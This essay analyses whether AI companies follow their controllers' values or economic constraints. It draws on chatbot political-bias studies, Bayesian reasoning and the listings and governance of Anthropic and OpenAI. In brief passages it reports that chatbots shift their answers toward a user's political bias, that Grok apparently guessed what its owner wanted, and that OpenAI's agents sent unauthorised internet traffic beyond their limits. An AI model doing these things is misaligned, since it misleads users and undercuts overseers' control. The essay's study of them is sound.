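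The clearest differences were between regions and languages. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models rated many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably. But the same model also gave different ratings in different languages, and its owner's values can't explain that variation because the owner was the same each time.

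Among the American models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were furthest apart. Gemini was more favourable to people associated with equality, inclusion and the environment, and Grok to those associated with national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance. Buyl and colleagues found that the models from OpenAI and Anthropic were similar to Grok, while Meta's were closer to Gemini. Grok's results seem to fit Musk's politics, but if owners' politics had determined the results, it would be surprising for his model to resemble that of OpenAI, the company he was suing.

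Customers may explain some of the other differences, as they did for most American newspapers. Of two Chinese companies' models, Baidu's was more favourable to China and Russia, and Alibaba's to the United States and Europe. Buyl and colleagues suggested that Baidu was serving its home market while Alibaba had international ambitions. Deliberate design can matter too. Teuken, a German model whose makers wanted it to reflect European values, was a clear outlier when answering in French and Spanish.

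The study has limits that its title doesn't show. Western figures are overrepresented, and some tags are wrong. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so a difference in ratings could partly reflect how a model judges tone. Most importantly, Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes, because most companies reveal too little about how they design their models. A peer-reviewed version came out in January 2026, and *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) presented it as evidence about both companies and countries. The evidence about countries is much stronger, and none of the evidence isolates the influence of an individual owner.

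A model's slant also depends on who is asking. La Banca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization*, reports that Brazilian researchers tested 21 models and found that all of them shifted their answers towards the user's bias. A conservative and a progressive could therefore test the same chatbot and each conclude that its owner agreed with them.

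### Why an instruction reveals more than an average

A model can lean in some direction because of its training text, the people who rated its answers during training, the customers its company hoped to attract or an order from its owner. An average score combines the effects of all four. A written instruction to favour the owner's opinions has far fewer possible causes. Researchers can also compare the model's answers before and after the date the instruction was added, and remove it to see whether the answers change back.

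Suppose, for illustration, that an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that an owner imposed his politics on a model.

| What the observer finds | How often, if the owner imposed his politics | How often, if he did not | Chance that he did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average slant matches the owner's politics | 60% | 30% | 67% |
| An instruction to favour his opinions | 30% | 1% | 97% |
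| No such instruction | 70% | 99% | 41% |

The matching slant makes the owner's influence only somewhat more likely, while the instruction makes it almost certain. Failing to find an instruction makes that influence only slightly less likely, because an owner can also shape a model through its training data or the people he hires, and outsiders can't easily inspect either.

Even when an instruction is clear, it matters who wrote it and why. An employee may have written it because the owner asked for it, or because she guessed, somewhat as Grok did, what he would want.

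## Observations that would separate the two accounts at AI companies

Most of what outsiders see at AI companies fits both the owner-values account and the constraint account, though a written order to favour an owner's opinions would be unusually clear evidence. Outsiders can learn more from an event if they work out beforehand how it should go under each account. Some suitable events could happen in 2027, while others, such as the death of a founder, may be decades away.

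### Six kinds of event

| Event | If controllers' values decide | If constraints decide | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A controller dies, leaves or loses the majority | Policies move towards the values of whoever gains control | Policies move only as much as rivals' policies do | Dated policies at the company and its rivals, before and after; the reason for the exit |
| A value that the controller professes becomes more expensive | The company pays a real price for it, and different companies give up at different prices | Companies give up at about the same price, and soon | What the company expected the policy to cost |
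| New evidence changes what the controller expects | Policies based on the old belief change, and policies based on values stay | Policies change only if customers, investors or regulators react | The controller's earlier reasons; the date they learned of the evidence |
| One person controls several companies | The companies share unusual policies | Each company resembles its own competitors | The same kind of decision at each company and its competitors |
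| Companies with different controllers face one shock | Responses follow the controllers' earlier views | Responses follow each company's cash, customers and legal position | Dated responses; finances just before the shock |
| A controller opposes a profitable plan that staff or directors support | The controller usually wins | The profitable plan usually wins | Both recommendations, their expected profits and the decision |

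Each of these tests has a confounder, meaning something else that could produce the same result.

**A change of control.** When a founder leaves and policy changes, trouble in the business may explain both. A founder's sudden death avoids most of this problem, but if the votes pass to a loyal relative, steady policy would fit either account. A sudden exit would be much more useful evidence if it gave control to someone with known views that differed from the founder's.

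Researchers can also look at policies that a new controller cannot change. Meta's settlement with the states fixes most of its limits on teenagers' accounts for ten years. If those limits changed as much as Meta's other policies after Mark Zuckerberg left, the cause would probably be something other than his successor's values.

A controller may keep an expensive policy because she expects to earn the money back through a better reputation, so the expense alone doesn't show that she values the policy itself. Comparing decisions that matter little to profit with decisions that matter a lot can help, because it shows both which way she leans and how strongly. If a company follows its controller's convictions only when doing so costs less than, say, 0.1% of revenue, the constraint account is right about the decisions with the most money at stake, even though the convictions are real.

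**New evidence.** Evidence that a model is dangerous may reach customers and regulators, who may then force a change that the controller would not have made. A company's response to its private test results is more informative. If it changes its plans before anyone outside has seen the results, it is probably acting on its own beliefs, though these may be beliefs about how outsiders will react.

Observers also need to know when people at the company understood the evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's engineers saw some of its agents' unauthorised internet traffic in May 2026, but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Anyone who assumed the engineers understood it in May could mistake their ignorance for indifference.

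Elon Musk has a majority of the votes at SpaceX but not at Tesla. If his values matter and voting control lets him act on them, SpaceX should follow his views more closely than Tesla does. The main confounder is financial interest, because a choice that costs one of his companies money may profit another. Researchers should therefore leave out decisions in which one of his companies buys from, sells to or competes with another. Because SpaceX and Tesla sell very different products, researchers should also compare decisions that both have to make, such as what to disclose after an accident, and measure each company against its own competitors.

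Companies facing the same shock rarely have the same amount at stake, as the Pentagon's demand in 2026 showed. Researchers could first predict each company's response from its finances and customers alone, then check whether the controllers' earlier views explain where the actual response differed. Companies may also copy whoever answers first, so the most informative replies are those they prepared before seeing anyone else's.

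**An internal dispute.** Staff who know what a controller wants may never recommend anything else, so a founder who never has to overrule anyone could be very powerful or quite weak. It would help if staff wrote down their recommendation before hearing the controller's opinion. It would also help if they wrote down the profit they expect, because a controller who rejects a plan may only have a different forecast.

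### How much one observation should change a person's mind

None of these tests is likely to settle the matter alone, so an observer has to combine the results. The standard method, Bayes' rule, works with odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation under one account ÷ its chance under the other).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks the two accounts are equally likely to be true of a company. The company then refuses a profitable customer. The observer gave a refusal a 60% chance if the controller's values determine the company's choices and a 30% chance if constraints do. The refusal is twice as likely under the owner-values account, so the odds in favor of that account rise from even to 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%.

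The company later delays a launch. The observer had given a delay a 40% chance under the owner-values account and a 10% chance under the constraint account. If the two decisions are independent, the odds in favor of the owner-values account rise fourfold to 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%.

But the company's researchers may have threatened to resign unless it both refused the customer and delayed the launch. A constrained company that refused the customer would then be more likely than other constrained companies to delay the launch. The observer must therefore ask how likely the delay was at a company that had already refused the customer.

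| How the two observations are related | Chance of the second, given the first: owner-values account | The same: constraint account | Odds after both | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | 10% | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Staff pressure sometimes causes both | 40% | 20% | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Constrained companies delay only when staff have also forced a refusal | 40% | 33% | 2.4 to 1 | 71% |
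| The second is another report of the same refusal | 100% | 100% | 2 to 1 | 67% |

In the third row, 10% of constrained companies delay and 30% refuse, and all those that delay also refuse, so a third of those that refuse also delay. The delay would quadruple the odds by itself, but once the refusal is counted, it raises them by only a fifth. The table keeps the owner-values figure at 40% for simplicity. If a controller's conviction also tended to produce both decisions together, that figure would be higher and the delay would raise the odds more.

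A sceptic who starts at odds of 1 to 4 in favour of the owner-values account would reach 2 to 1 if the observations were independent. In the third row, the same person would reach only 0.6 to 1, or about 38%, and would still think the constraint account more likely.

Seemingly separate pieces of evidence about an AI company often have a common cause. OpenAI paused training twice and shelved a launch in 2026, and all three decisions may have come from a single discovery that its agents did not stay within their limits. Counting them as three separate signs of what its leaders value would be a mistake.

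The percentages are also guesses, and anyone who picks them after the event can reach almost any conclusion. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend a practice from medicine, where researchers write down before a trial what will count as success. A useful prediction about an AI company would include the event, the policy to watch, a deadline, the chance of each result under each account, and which results would leave the odds unchanged.

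### Anthropic's first years on the stock market

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 raised a lot of money and gave its seven founders a majority of the general vote. If the company now behaves differently from before, either change could be the reason. Comparing its first months as a listed company with later years would be more useful, because it will probably have less freedom once it has spent much of the money, while the founders should still have their majority. If the company becomes less willing to delay models or refuse customers as its cash runs down, that would support the constraint account. If it stays as willing, that would support the owner-values account, unless revenue has grown enough to replace the cash.

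The listing also removed some conditions on Anthropic's funding. Zinner explains that the chip maker AMD had agreed to invest up to $5 billion as Anthropic installed its chips and met certain milestones. AMD paid $2.5 billion of that at the listing, without waiting for the milestones. Google paid about $10 billion and reduced the financing Anthropic could later request by the same amount. If suppliers' conditions had been influencing Anthropic's choices, that influence should have weakened slightly. But the sums are small beside Anthropic's spending commitments, so any effect may be too small to detect.

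The founders' charitable pledges offer another test, because giving away shares reduces their economic stake but need not reduce their votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still help direct the controlling vote. If the founders' own wealth has kept them from making costly choices, Anthropic should make more such choices after they give away the promised 80%, whereas the gifts should change nothing if the pressure has come from customers and rivals.

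A founder may also care how much donated shares are worth to the charity. Dario Amodei, for instance, can still vote about 4.6 million shares that belong to charitable funds, according to Financial Express. The test would work better after the charities had sold their shares, when neither the founders nor the causes they support would lose much from a fall in the price.

### When a founder leaves the voting group

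If one of Anthropic's seven founders left, the vote that directs their controlling share could tie. When all seven vote for or against a proposal, one side has a majority, but six could split three against three. Lichtenberg explains that when the founders cannot agree, their share follows the split among the ordinary shares, of which they own only about 22%. Outside investors could then decide a question that the founders had previously decided.

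Researchers could compare the kinds of proposal that pass before and after a founder leaves. The comparison would be unreliable if the founder left because of a dispute over such proposals, since the dispute might have changed the minds of those who stayed. A departure because of illness would allow a better comparison.

The founders' special voting power will end if enough of them leave. Libnanews' *Anthropic* describes the timetable given in the final prospectus. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back, without payment, the share that carries this power. Ordinary shareholders would then decide general questions and elect the directors whom the trust does not choose.

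Outsiders would therefore have about 18 months to write down predictions and record existing policies. Managers would have the same time to please the incoming voters, so a researcher who compared only the weeks before and after the handover might miss most of the change. The comparison should start with the period before anyone expected the founders to leave.

### One delayed listing and several reasons

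OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 but did not commit to a date. The company explained that some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company" (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). Later that month, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) relayed reports that Sam Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March.

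In September 2026, Sam Altman ruled out listing OpenAI that year. He gave safety and alignment work as the reason, according to *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026). *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that market conditions were not the cause. By November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought the company would probably be ready in 2027, according to *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says* (UA.News).

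All of these reasons could be true, but they lead to different predictions. If OpenAI was waiting for a higher valuation, it should go public soon after investors are willing to buy at that valuation, even if the safety work is unfinished. If safety was the reason, it should keep waiting until that work is done, even while investors are offering a good price. Outsiders can't check this properly unless OpenAI specifies the work it wants to finish, because otherwise it can go public whenever the price is right and announce that the work is done.

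The listing would also test the values of the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors. Investors might pay more if the foundation gave up some of its powers, so keeping them could mean accepting a lower price. But the foundation would need the attorneys general to agree to any change in its 2025 commitments, so keeping its powers would be evidence of its values only if the states had been willing to let it give them up.

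### Succession at Meta and SpaceX

Zuckerberg and Musk are both chief executives and controllers of their companies, so it is hard to tell whether their influence comes from managing the company or from holding the votes. If Zuckerberg appointed a new chief executive but kept his shares, Meta would have a new manager under the same controller. A large change in policy would then probably mean that the manager mattered. If policy stayed the same, Zuckerberg might still be making the decisions, or the market might leave Meta little choice. A later transfer of his votes would help distinguish those two explanations.

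At SpaceX, the politics of the Grok chatbot would be worth tracking, because Musk has openly tried to influence them. Researchers could start now, asking each version of Grok and its rivals the same questions. They should save the answers, because a company can withdraw old versions of its model. If control of SpaceX changed and Grok moved towards the new controller's politics while its customers stayed much the same, that would be strong evidence for the owner-values account.

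Other parts of SpaceX's business would be less informative, because a successor who kept selling rockets to the government might share Musk's views or might just want the revenue.

### Records that would help

The most useful evidence would be what a controller knew and expected just before a decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed in October 2026 that AI companies record every major decision before acting on it. Each record would name the person responsible for the decision and anyone who overrode a warning. It would also include the evidence, any challenge to the plan, and whether the company could still reverse the decision. The company would add the outcome later. An independent supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary.

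These records are meant to hold people accountable, but researchers could also use them to study motives. Naming the owner of a decision would show whether the controller made it or left it to an employee. Recording a challenge made beforehand would show that somebody had offered an alternative, and recording the evidence would limit what the controller could later claim not to have known. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea.

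The record would also need a forecast of the profit from each option. Without one, a researcher could see that a controller had delayed a launch, but not whether she had expected the delay to cost her money.

Companies could publish counts of safety objections and of the plans changed in response without revealing any secrets. Suppose staff at one company raise safety objections to 20 plans worth little money and 10 worth a lot. The controller changes 11 of the less valuable plans and one of the more valuable ones. That would suggest the controller cares about safety, but rarely enough to give up a lot of money. The objections to the more valuable plans might have been weaker, though, so the supervisor would have to judge their quality.

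Rosenbacke and colleagues also want companies to publish how long each model took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it. Each company would state in advance which checks must finish before its next major step. If a company followed its rule for a year and then overrode it the week a rival launched a better model, competition would be the most likely reason.

Such records could still mislead. Staff might log an objection after the decision, too late to change it. A controller who expects others to read her reasons will write down respectable ones, and too much personal exposure may push her towards the choice that is easiest to defend. Many of her most important choices, such as whom to hire, might never appear. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the records to cover not only launches but also earlier decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to treat as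 minor. That would help, but a company willing to publish all this voluntarily may not be typical.

### Too many explanations for too few companies

Even with excellent records, researchers would have only a handful of companies to compare. A company's conduct could plausibly depend on its controller's values, beliefs or economic stake, or on the company's cash, customers, staff, history, legal position or distance behind the leading company. These nine possible explanations outnumber the leading AI companies in many comparisons.

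With so few companies, some explanation will often fit by chance. Of the four companies that answered the Pentagon's demand, one refused. Suppose we assigned each company nine unrelated yes-or-no features by tossing a coin. Any one feature would have a one in eight chance of perfectly separating the company that refused from the other three. The chance that at least one of the nine would do so is 1 − (7/8)⁹, or about 70%. With seven companies, that chance would fall to about 13%, but real features tend to be correlated, so several explanations may fit equally well.

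Following one company through a change avoids part of this problem, because its history and much of its staff stay the same. Predicting which feature will matter also helps, because it rules out a lucky fit with one of the other eight. Studying more decisions from the same company helps less than it seems to. A hundred detailed records from Meta could reveal a great deal about Zuckerberg but very little about how another founder would use the same power.
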